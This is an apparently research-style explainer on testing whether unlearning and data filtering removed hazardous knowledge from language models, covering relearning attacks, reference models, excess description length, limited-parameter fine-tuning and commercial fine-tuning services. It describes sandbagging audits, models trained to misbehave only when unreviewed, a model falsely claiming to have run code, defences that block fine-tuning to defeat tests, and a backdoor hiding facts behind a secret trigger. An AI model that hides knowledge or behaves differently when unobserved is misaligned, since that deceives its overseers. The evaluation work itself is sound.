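If held-out accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, the tester still has to check that the model works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares unlearning methods by how they change a model's weights. It also gives each unlearned model the same short fine-tuning on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 69.8% on the WMDP biosecurity questions and 65.7% on general MMLU questions.

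| Unlearning method | Biosecurity, before and after fine-tuning | General questions, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 24.0% → 25.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

After gradient ascent, the model scored close to chance on everything, and fine-tuning didn't fix this. Because it couldn't answer ordinary questions either, its biosecurity scores don't show whether it still has hazardous knowledge. Taken alone, the biosecurity scores would suggest that gradient ascent removed the knowledge and RMU did not.

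The 50 documents may have contained some of the answers, so these were not split-fact tests. But relearning from the documents probably doesn't explain the RMU and NPO results. The two models had lost very different amounts of accuracy, yet both returned to within half a point of the original score on 1,273 questions. It would be a strange coincidence if each had learned just enough new facts from the documents to make up its loss.

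A small recovery can also mean that there was nothing to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and its biosecurity score afterward was 83.0%, slightly above the original 81.5%. Fine-tuning then changed its average score on the hazardous questions by about a tenth of a point. This model had never lost the ability to answer, but someone who looked only at the number of points recovered might conclude that it had resisted relearning.

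Repairing a broken model can also be mistaken for recovering hidden knowledge. Gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B near chance on both hazardous and general questions. After Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned it, its average score on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions rose from about 24.5% to 41%. Some of the old knowledge may have returned, but the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models scored roughly 41% on the biosecurity questions despite having seen very little of the material. A model could gain many of those points by regaining the ability to read questions and rule out implausible options, without remembering anything hazardous.

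Testing general knowledge before and after fine-tuning helps show whether the fine-tuning recovered hidden facts or only repaired the model's ability to answer questions. The Llama model unlearned with RMU was already answering general questions normally, and its general score didn't rise, so repair can't explain why its biosecurity score doubled. If both scores rise together from chance, the tester should rely on arbitrary facts that a repaired model could not guess.

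### Why one learning rate is not enough

A bad choice of fine-tuning settings can hide a recovery. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The model barely changes if the rate is too low, and training can wreck it if the rate is too high.

Some developers of unlearning methods have tried to make fine-tuning difficult, so that suppressed knowledge stays suppressed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences against relearning and found that varying the learning rate defeated all of them. For example, a model protected with the tamper-resistant method TAR improved only from 29.0% to 30.7% accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions in 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% in about 126 steps at five times that rate. A tester who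 had tried only the lowest rate would have reported that the defence worked.

Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. After trying many combinations of learning rate and training length, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single learning rate for every model, so the models' low scores after fine-tuning don't rule out recovery under other settings.

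The sweep by Rosati and colleagues shows that a defence against fine-tuning failed, but it doesn't by itself show that the model had kept the knowledge. A heavily filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, also included in the sweep, started at 40.8% and passed 60% at the highest rate too, so fine-tuning can evidently teach much of what this test measures. To show that removal failed, a tester still needs held-out facts or some way to use the speed of learning as evidence.

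Trying many settings also raises the chance of getting a high score by luck, so the reference model should get the same number of attempts. Not every fine-tuning service lets customers choose the learning rate.

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef, that held up in their sweep. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers that set how strongly a few layers respond to their input, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay almost the same, but ordinary fine-tuning quickly makes the model unstable. When they applied a strong enough version to an unlearned Llama model, training broke the model at every learning rate they tried. They could undo the defence by adding further layers, but this requires access to the model itself.

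A customer of a hosted service couldn't do that. A developer could therefore use something like SpecDef to make a relearning test fail without removing any knowledge. SpecDef blocks training on every subject, so it would be an odd choice for a company that sells fine-tuning, but a future version might block only some subjects. The invented facts are a partial check here too. If the model can't learn those either, its failure to recover the real facts is almost no evidence about whether they are still in the weights. This check would miss a defence that blocked only the hazardous subject, unless the invented facts were also about that subject.

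## How can relearning be told from learning for the first time?

When a tester can't split the missing knowledge into independent facts, they have to judge by how fast the ability returns during fine-tuning. This is the case for skills, for subjects where one fact implies the next, and when the tester knows only a few dozen of the facts. Suppressed knowledge usually comes back after much less training than it takes to teach a model something new. But to tell whether a recovery is fast, the tester has to compare it with how fast an equally capable model that never learned the subject learns it, and outsiders seldom have such a model. Some newer methods measure how much information the model takes in, or limit how much of the model can change, but they also need comparisons.

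### Why speed needs a comparison

Suppose a closed model's score on a set of virology questions rises from 30% to 60% after 200 steps of fine-tuning on virology papers. The model may have had the knowledge all along, or it may have learned quickly from good papers. A model that knows general biology well has less to learn than a weaker one. The number of steps also depends on the learning rate and on how many examples the model sees in each step. The researchers who tested selective gradient masking on Wikipedia avoided this problem by also measuring how long a model trained without biology took to learn.

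*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how badly a test can mislead without such a model. For each of ten classes, the researchers retrained an image classifier from scratch without that class, and it then recognised none of the class's test pictures. A relearning attack from earlier work raised accuracy on the missing class to between 39% and 86%, averaging 70%. The original classifier, trained on all the classes, averaged 85%. Someone who saw only the jump from zero to 70% would wrongly conclude that the class was still in the weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, likewise found that fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of language models that were not deliberately underperforming.

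Slow recovery can mislead too, because developers can train for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats slow relearning as a goal of unlearning. The researchers retrain the unlearned model on the forgotten data for 100 passes and add up its error after each pass, so a model that relearns slowly gets a high total. A high total could mean either that the information is missing or that the model resists training, as it does with SpecDef. Comparing the model with a reference model that never knew the subject would help here as well. If the unlearned model learns the subject more slowly than the reference model, it is probably resisting the training.

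A good reference model would match the model under test in size, design, general training data and later training, and lack only the subject in question. For a closed frontier model, only the developer could make one, and it would have to pay for a second pretraining run. Outsiders have to use substitutes, such as open models trained on filtered data, but these are much weaker. An older version of the closed model may have the same hidden knowledge, and also differs in other ways. A tester could also train small reference models and extrapolate to a large one, but studies disagree about how recovery changes with size.

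### Models that never saw the data

*Deep Ignorance* provides the closest thing to a public reference for hazardous biology. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, and an unfiltered model of the same design on the same number of tokens. They then tried to teach the filtered models what the filter had removed by training them twice on 24,453 documents about the subject, a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that redirects the activations harmful text produces.

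The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This comparison may be more useful to a tester. Like the unrelated examples that undid RMU, the Wikipedia text is very unlikely to supply the answers, so the tester can interpret a recovery without a reference model.

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it from a passage in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even then. So if a closed model can answer questions from passages on other subjects but not from a passage on this one, some form of suppression is probably the cause. This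 doesn't prove that the weights contain the knowledge, because circuit breaking had the same effect on models that had never learned it.

The 10,000-step figure is not a reliable estimate of how long an ignorant model normally takes to learn, because *Deep Ignorance* used one learning rate for these runs, and the sweep by Rosati and colleagues showed that a heavily filtered model can improve a good deal at a higher rate. The kind of filter also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens inside documents.

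Rathi and Radford compared the compute used to train each filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their largest filtered models had used about 30 times as much with document filtering and over 7,000 times as much with token filtering. A developer could truthfully describe either model as trained on filtered data, but the token-filtered model knows far less medicine. A tester who used the document-filtered model as the reference could easily set the wrong threshold for ignorance. Rathi and Radford also found token filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

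### The protein-model study

A study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, shows that a model can learn a missing subject quickly and with little compute even when filtering the pretraining data worked. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it matched the score of the unfiltered model of the same size.

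The filter was quite selective. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest version raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.006 nats. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins, and the gap closed at every size. The table shows how much computing this took for a broad group of viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations).

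| Model size | Computing needed to match the unfiltered twin |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million weights | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

At $4 an hour for a high-end GPU, the compute in the last row would cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures leave out the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant data is public.

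A tester who judged by speed alone would probably conclude that the protein filter had failed. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion for pretraining. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries, so if those proteins are about as long as the rest, the unfiltered model was trained on roughly 15 billion tokens of them. The filtered model caught up with less than a tenth as many tokens.

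But the fine-tuning had little or nothing to uncover, because the broadest filter had left out the viral proteins and their close relatives. The model learned about them from the fine-tuning data. It learned quickly because it had already learned a lot about proteins in general and the fine-tuning data was all on the missing subject. The original gap between the twins shows that the filter had an effect. Recovery shows that fine-tuning can undo that effect, which is a problem for safety but doesn't contradict a claim about what knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

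Another experiment in the study shows why the reference model has to receive the same fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its score at predicting these effects in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, so most of the filtered model's gain was a general improvement at the task rather than a recovery of hidden knowledge about viruses.

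The study also suggests that extrapolating from small reference models is risky. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues note that this is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

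### Excess description length

Counting steps treats every step as equal, but a model may learn a great deal from one example and nothing from the next. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much information a model absorbs, in bits. They aim to distinguish elicitation, where fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, where it adds a new one.

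The measure starts from the model's loss on each answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability q, its loss is −log₂ q bits, which is also the length of the shortest message that would tell it the answer. A model with no idea about a four-choice question gives each option 25%, so the right answer costs 2 bits. At 87% the cost is 0.2 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is then

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L.

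Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss, in bits, on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and L is its average loss on a new question after training. The sum is the number of bits it takes to encode all the training answers as the model learns. The second term is the number of bits the final model would use to encode the same number of new answers. The difference is the information the model gained from the training data that also helps it with new questions.

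Suppose a tester fine-tunes two models on 1,000 four-choice questions. Both models' loss starts at 2 bits per question and ends at 0.2. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after ten questions and stays there, while the second's falls evenly over all 1,000.

| | Sudden improvement | Even improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to encode the training answers | 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 |
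| Bits the final model needs for 1,000 new answers | 200 | 200 |
| Excess description length | 18 | 900 |

The two models would score the same as each other on tests, both before and after fine-tuning. The first model's 18 bits suggest elicitation, while the second's 900 bits suggest teaching. Ten examples could hardly have taught the first model enough to answer hundreds of varied questions, so they probably just showed it what to do.

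The tester can also repeat the training with datasets of different sizes. The first model absorbs 18 bits whether it trains on 100 questions or 1,000, so its EDL per question falls from 0.18 to 0.018 bits. Donoway and colleagues expect this steady fall whenever fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, EDL per question can rise at first, because a model that has seen only part of a subject still does badly on the rest. For example, if a task involves 100 separate concepts and each question covers one at random, covering them all takes about 519 questions on average.

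A low EDL is weak evidence of relearning unless the model also improves on new questions. If the questions are about unrelated, arbitrary facts, a model with no knowledge of them can memorise the training answers and still need 2 bits for each new one. Its EDL is about 2,000 − 2,000, or zero. A model with suppressed knowledge of the same facts could improve sharply on the new questions while absorbing only a few bits. For independent facts, improvement on new questions is therefore enough to distinguish the two models, as in the recovery of held-out facts. EDL is more useful for skills and connected subjects, where even a model with no prior knowledge would improve on new questions.

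A model can improve quickly during fine-tuning without relearning the removed knowledge. A capable model can learn from a handful of examples to choose the longest option, and *Deep Ignorance* found that this strategy alone scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. Learning the answer format also causes a quick early drop in loss. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, which corrects for the format but not for the longest-option strategy.

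EDL also depends on how the tester trains the model. At a lower learning rate, the first model might need 100 questions instead of ten to reach 0.2 bits, and its EDL would be 180. Nobody has established a number of bits that separates relearning from first-time learning, so a result of 180 would be hard to interpret without a reference model trained with the same settings. A defence that slows relearning could also raise the EDL of knowledge that is still in the weights. Calculating EDL requires the loss on each batch before the model trains on it, so an outsider can calculate it only if the fine-tuning service returns suitable training logs.

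### Evidence for the distinction

The experiments so far support the basic idea, though they tested only ordinary abilities. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from one example were enough to elicit a large part of what a model could do. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

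Donoway and colleagues describe two checks on these results. When they shuffled the training answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, the information it needed for a later task dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The second check is more convincing because they knew the model had already learned the skill. But nobody had tried to make the model unlearn it, and a skill that a model has not been asked to use may be much easier to bring out than knowledge that a developer has worked to suppress.

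An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited how many of the model's parameters could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Because 100 parameters can hold very little new knowledge, most of the improvement in the smallest runs must have come from what the model already knew.

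### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

If a small change to the weights can bring out an existing ability but not teach a new one, limiting the size of the change could test whether a model already had the ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used this idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) to look for behaviours that models show only in rare circumstances.

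1. They collected a few hundred examples of the behaviour they suspected.
2. They fine-tuned the model on these, usually for 100 steps, letting only a random fraction of the trainable weights change.
3. They had another model grade how strongly the behaviour appeared in responses to new prompts.
4. They divided this grade by the grade the model reached when all the trainable weights could change, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others.
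5. They repeated the procedure on controls, either similar models without the behaviour or other behaviours in the same model.

The first experiment used five copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the responses. One flattered users by accepting bad arguments, for example, and another left out warnings about obvious risks. Each copy had a control that always behaved well. None of ten prompting methods distinguished the copies from their controls. Fine-tuning only some of the weights did, and for most of the behaviours the difference was clearest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change. When too few could change, neither model learned anything, and when too many could, the controls learned the behaviour as well and the difference disappeared.

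The method also worked with training examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues used such examples to tell the ordinary Qwen3-14B apart from seven models that other researchers had built. They then tested Gemma 3 27B, which nobody had deliberately altered but which tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 15% to 25% of the add-on weights was enough to bring out this tendency almost fully. Two models of similar size without the tendency required training a larger share.

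One of the experiments used no reference model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but a large search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on each behaviour separately. With 5% of the weights trainable, the false claims about code reached 64% of their full strength, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

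An outsider could adapt this to a closed model by comparing the hazardous subject with subjects the model can't know, such as events after its training data ends. If fine-tuning could teach the hazardous subject with far fewer trainable weights than the other subjects required, that would suggest the model had learned it before. The comparison would only be fair if the subjects were about equally hard to learn, so the tester would need several comparison subjects.

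It is unknown whether this would work for removed knowledge, because Kane and colleagues tested only behaviours. Any chatbot can flatter a user or skip a warning, and the experiments measured how readily each model did so. A model that never learned a fact can't produce it at all, so its difference from a model that suppresses the fact might be larger and easier to detect. But unlearning may change the weights so much that a small adjustment can't reverse it, in which case the two models would look the same.

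Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. When only 5% of the weights could change, the method failed to bring out one of the five trained behaviours, which was leaving tasks unfinished. The tester has to control which weights change, and the experiments used direct access to the models. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could modify their fine-tuning services so that testers can run the method on closed models.

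## Can these tests be run on commercial fine-tuning services?

An outsider can run a relearning test on some closed models through commercial fine-tuning services, but the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on the public lists of tunable models. OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Google still sells fine-tuning for its Gemini 3 models, though apparently not for Gemini 4. The split-facts test mainly requires training on some facts and holding back others, which customers of these services can do. A direct test with hazardous material is much harder because providers screen both the training examples and the tuned model.

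### What the customer controls

The customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired answers, chooses a model and starts a job. When the job finishes, the customer gets the name of the fine-tuned model and can send it prompts. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50, so the few hundred facts in a typical relearning test are plenty.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describe similar services. The table compares what a relearning test needs with what the three services provide.

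| What the test needs | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Facts that stay out of the training | Full control, because the customer writes the training file |
| Several learning rates | A multiplier on a base rate that the provider sets |
| Scores from early in the training | A saved copy after each pass through the examples, though OpenAI and Microsoft keep only the last three |
| A record of the loss | Validation loss from all three, and training loss at each step from Microsoft and Google |
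| A choice of which weights change | None, except that Google lets customers choose the size of the add-on |
| A reference model with the same training | Only the other models on the provider's list |

The learning rate multiplier lets a tester try several learning rates. Microsoft suggests values from 0.02 to 0.2 and says the service multiplies them by the pretraining learning rate. A tester who doesn't know that rate can compare runs with each other but can't reproduce the learning rate from an experiment on an open model.

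The service can save its first copy of the model after recovery has begun to fade. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, fading began within about 40 steps. With the 628 training facts in Deeb and Roger's test and one example per step, a single pass takes 628 steps. If the job makes ten passes, OpenAI keeps copies only from the eighth, ninth and tenth. The tester can avoid this problem by running several short jobs, for example with 20, 40 and 80 examples and one pass each.

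The logs may be good enough to estimate excess description length, which requires the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. Training software normally calculates the loss before it updates the weights, so Microsoft's log should contain roughly the right numbers if the tester uses one example per step and a single pass. Google's list of settings has no batch size, so its customers may get only averages over several examples. The formula also needs the final model's loss on new questions, which the service will calculate if the tester uploads them as a validation file. But the tester then has to trust the provider not to train on them. It is safer to keep the held-out facts off the provider's servers until training has finished, and then ask about them in prompts.

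Customers cannot choose the optimiser, the rule that turns losses into weight changes. Microsoft, which uses LoRA, and Google Cloud both train a small add-on of extra parameters. That should be enough for many relearning tests, since Kane and colleagues got results by training only part of an add-on. Google offers a choice of add-on sizes, but this is at best a crude substitute for the control Kane and colleagues had over how many weights could change.

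Some providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers and the customer's scoring function rewards the good ones. This is poorly suited to testing for arbitrary facts because the model gets no reward until it happens to produce the right answer. It might work better for testing skills.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages:

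- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start a job.
- Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start one either.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job on the self-serve platform.
- On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

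Testers who have never used the service are therefore already excluded. A tester who still qualifies and starts a job on 5 January will have about nine days to question the tuned model. That is long enough to run thousands of prompts, but other researchers won't be able to repeat the experiment afterwards. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they would have to arrange this with its sales team.

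The choice of models was already narrow. OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. GPT-4o, which was available earlier, is the most relevant here because it is the closed model for which OpenAI specifically described filtering out CBRN material. A successful relearning test could have shown that hazardous knowledge got into the model despite the filtering.

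### What other providers offer

The table below draws on Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Microsoft's guide as of May 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* from July, and Alibaba Cloud's *Reinforcement learning training*.

| Provider | Closed or hosted models open to fine-tuning | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | No Gemini 4 model |
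| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Reinforcement only for o4-mini and GPT-5, with GPT-5 in private preview |
| Amazon | Several of its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | No newer Claude model |
| Alibaba | Several Qwen models, including Qwen3.6-flash | An account manager has to switch on reinforcement training |

Google's fine-tuning service is the most useful to a new tester. Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that this model scored 45.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, so the model evidently has a lot of specialist knowledge to test. But Google's public statements about filtering are too general for a result on this model to contradict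 them.

Google also released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in October and November. Its release notes describe their features at length but don't mention fine-tuning.

Anthropic's models are even less accessible. The only one on Amazon's fine-tuning list is Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024, although AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that Amazon also serves Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The fine-tuning list is older than Opus 5.5, but it also left out every Claude model released in the two years before it.

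GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model on these lists, but Microsoft warns that some subscribers may not have access to it. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose training data OpenAI filtered to remove hazardous biology. A tester could fine-tune gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o in the same way and compare them, but gpt-oss-20b would be a poor reference model because nobody has established that it never learned the subject.

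### How well the services teach new facts

A tester needs to know how much new knowledge a fine-tuning service can teach a model. If the service teaches poorly, strong recovery is better evidence that the model already had the knowledge. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this for five models that OpenAI and Google offered at the time.

The experiment used two kinds of new information: 50 questions about news from September 2024, after the models' training data ended, and 150 facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight, occupation and favourite colour. Each model was trained on the questions and answers for up to 30 passes, then asked the same questions in both the original wording and reworded. The table shows the best score from any stage of training.

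| Model | News, original wording | News, reworded | Invented people, original wording | Invented people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

Scores on the reworded questions averaged 37% but ranged from zero to near-perfect. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise new facts more easily, but this is hard to judge from five models whose providers did not disclose how they trained them.

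Even when the models could repeat the facts they had learned, this did little to help them answer questions that depended on those facts. For example, a model that had learned the invented people's weights might be asked whether one of them weighed more than 150 pounds, or more than someone else. Training changed the scores on such questions by at most nine points in either direction.

The models did worse still when fine-tuning had to replace existing knowledge. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned them on new names for functions in a programming library, and no model used the new names correctly in more than 18% of coding tasks. For changes to medical guidelines, scores on short case descriptions ranged from 16% to 54%. The average over both subjects was 19%.

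### What weak teaching means for a relearning test

Weak teaching of new facts matters most when the held-out facts are related to the training facts, because the training could then supply some of the answers. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a hosted model on general articles about a subject, and the model's score on open questions rises from 5% to 60%. The training file also contains invented facts, and the model correctly answers reworded questions about only 20% of them. Teaching is then unlikely to explain most of the 55-point rise.

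One weakness of this comparison is that a model may learn real facts more easily than invented ones if the real facts fit with what it already knows. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why medical updates worked better than coding updates: the new recommendation may already have been among the models' possible answers, while the new function names were entirely unfamiliar. The argument from weak teaching is not very convincing anyway on a service where fine-tuning teaches as well as it did for GPT-4o mini.

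The Gemini results show how a weak fine-tuning service can make a failed removal look successful. In most replies about the invented people, the tuned models still stated that no such person was known, even though the training file contained the answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse. A service with that limitation would probably not bring out suppressed facts that were missing from the training file, so a tester would find no recovery even if the weights still contained those facts.

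Small differences in format can also hide a recovery. In one published example, GPT-4o had learned that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, but it answered 126 when Wu and colleagues kept the wording of the question and changed the instructions around it. Microsoft advises customers to give a tuned model the same instructions they used in training. In a relearning test, the held-out questions should therefore have the same format and instructions as the training questions.

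These measurements are two years old, and Wu and colleagues mostly used the default settings. Google has since replaced the models that learned almost nothing, and fine-tuning on its current service may work much better. A tester could check this by including invented facts in the training file and seeing whether the model learns them.

### Screening of training data and tuned models

A direct test would train a model on some hazardous facts and ask it about others. Providers have good reason to block this, because researchers have shown that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards on hosted models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three common defences: filtering the training data, evaluating the tuned model and moderating its use. A provider could therefore block the test when the tester uploads the file, when training ends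 or when the tester asks the questions.

OpenAI checks every tuned model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The result is weak evidence about removal, because the categories cover general behaviour and a model can fail one without knowing anything about weapons. A tester should record a blocked model as a missing result, like a blocked answer in a sampling test.

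Screening also skews which results outsiders can obtain. A tuned model that starts giving detailed hazardous answers is the strongest evidence that removal failed, but it is also the model the provider is most likely to block. The models that pass screening will tend to be those that recovered little of the removed knowledge. If outsiders report only on these, the removal will look more successful than it was.

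Testers could use the WMDP questions instead of hazardous material, since experts selected them to be safe to publish, but a file with hundreds of biosecurity questions may still trigger a filter. Disguising the material to get it through would defeat a safeguard that protects the public. If a test requires hazardous material, the tester should arrange it with the developer.

### Harmless stand-in topics

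A tester can use a harmless topic to check, without the developer's help, whether the service can reveal suppressed knowledge. This check is possible because all three main services let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned.

1. The tester chooses several hundred harmless facts that the model knows, such as the dates of historical events.
2. The tester fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about them, while still answering questions about other dates.
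3. The tester fine-tunes the resulting model on the correct answers to half of the hidden facts.
4. The tester asks about the other half.

The tester knows that the original model had these facts. If the second round of fine-tuning doesn't recover them, the service or its settings are too weak to detect even simple suppression, and a failure to recover hazardous facts would mean very little. Recovering them is an easy test, though, because the first round may have changed only a small add-on, which the second can readily reverse. A developer who trained the whole model to suppress a subject might have hidden it much more thoroughly.

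Tests on a harmless stand-in subject don't show whether the hazardous knowledge is in the weights, because the developer may have filtered one subject but not the other, or used different methods on the two. Ordinary virology is a closer stand-in for hazardous virology than historical dates are. But a model that can answer textbook virology questions may still lack the specialised facts that a narrow filter was meant to remove, so testing ordinary virology would mostly show how broad the filter was.

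The best stand-in would be a harmless subject that the developer had removed in the same way as the hazardous one. A developer could create one by adding documents about invented organisations to both the training data and the forget set. Outsiders could then run the full split-facts test on those organisations without handling anything dangerous. Strong recovery would show that the method had failed on the invented material, and would be good reason to doubt that it had worked on the hazardous material.

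### Usage terms and protection for researchers

Access to a service doesn't give a tester permission to try to recover hazardous knowledge with it. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes the same safety checks for every customer and mentions no exemption for safety research. According to Google's release notes, a special section of its service terms for frontier models covers Gemini 4 Neon, and another section covers a version for cybersecurity work.

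A tester can also put other people's access at risk. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced labels that let companies reselling its models trace a policy violation to an individual user, partly to help prevent enforcement against a whole project (Google Cloud's unit for dividing up a customer's work). A university group that shares one project could therefore lose access because one member asked about biological weapons.

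Providers make exceptions for people they have vetted. Google offers its cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4 only to customers it has approved for defensive work through its Fairwind Program. A similar arrangement for relearning tests would need to specify what material the tester may upload, which safety checks the provider will switch off, and whether the tester may publish a result that contradicts the developer's claim.

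## Why can no outside test show that knowledge is gone?

A model that holds a fact can behave exactly like one that never learned it, except in response to a prompt that no tester will ever send. Outside tests can therefore prove that a removal failed, but never that it succeeded. Hosted fine-tuning makes the tests much stronger if an honest developer has failed to remove the knowledge, but it adds much less if the developer is deceptive, because the developer also runs the fine-tuning service.

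### Two models that no tester can tell apart

Suppose model A never learned a certain fact. Model B learned it, but responds exactly as A would unless the prompt contains a secret string of 128 random bits, in which case B states the fact. An outsider can send prompts to one of the two models and must work out which one it is.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Until the tester happens to send the right one, B's responses follow the same probabilities as A's, so they give no hint about the string and the tester can only guess. If the tester's prompts contain q different candidate strings, the probability that one of them is right is at most

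q / 2¹²⁸.

Someone who tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

The same bound applies to any way of judging the responses. If a test always returns a verdict of "knowledge present" or "knowledge absent", the probability of an "absent" verdict can differ between A and B by at most q/2¹²⁸. A test that correctly returns "absent" for A 95% of the time also wrongly returns it for B 95% of the time. Translation, repeated sampling and automated prompt search don't change this, because they only affect which prompts the tester sends. Token probabilities don't help either if B's match A's.

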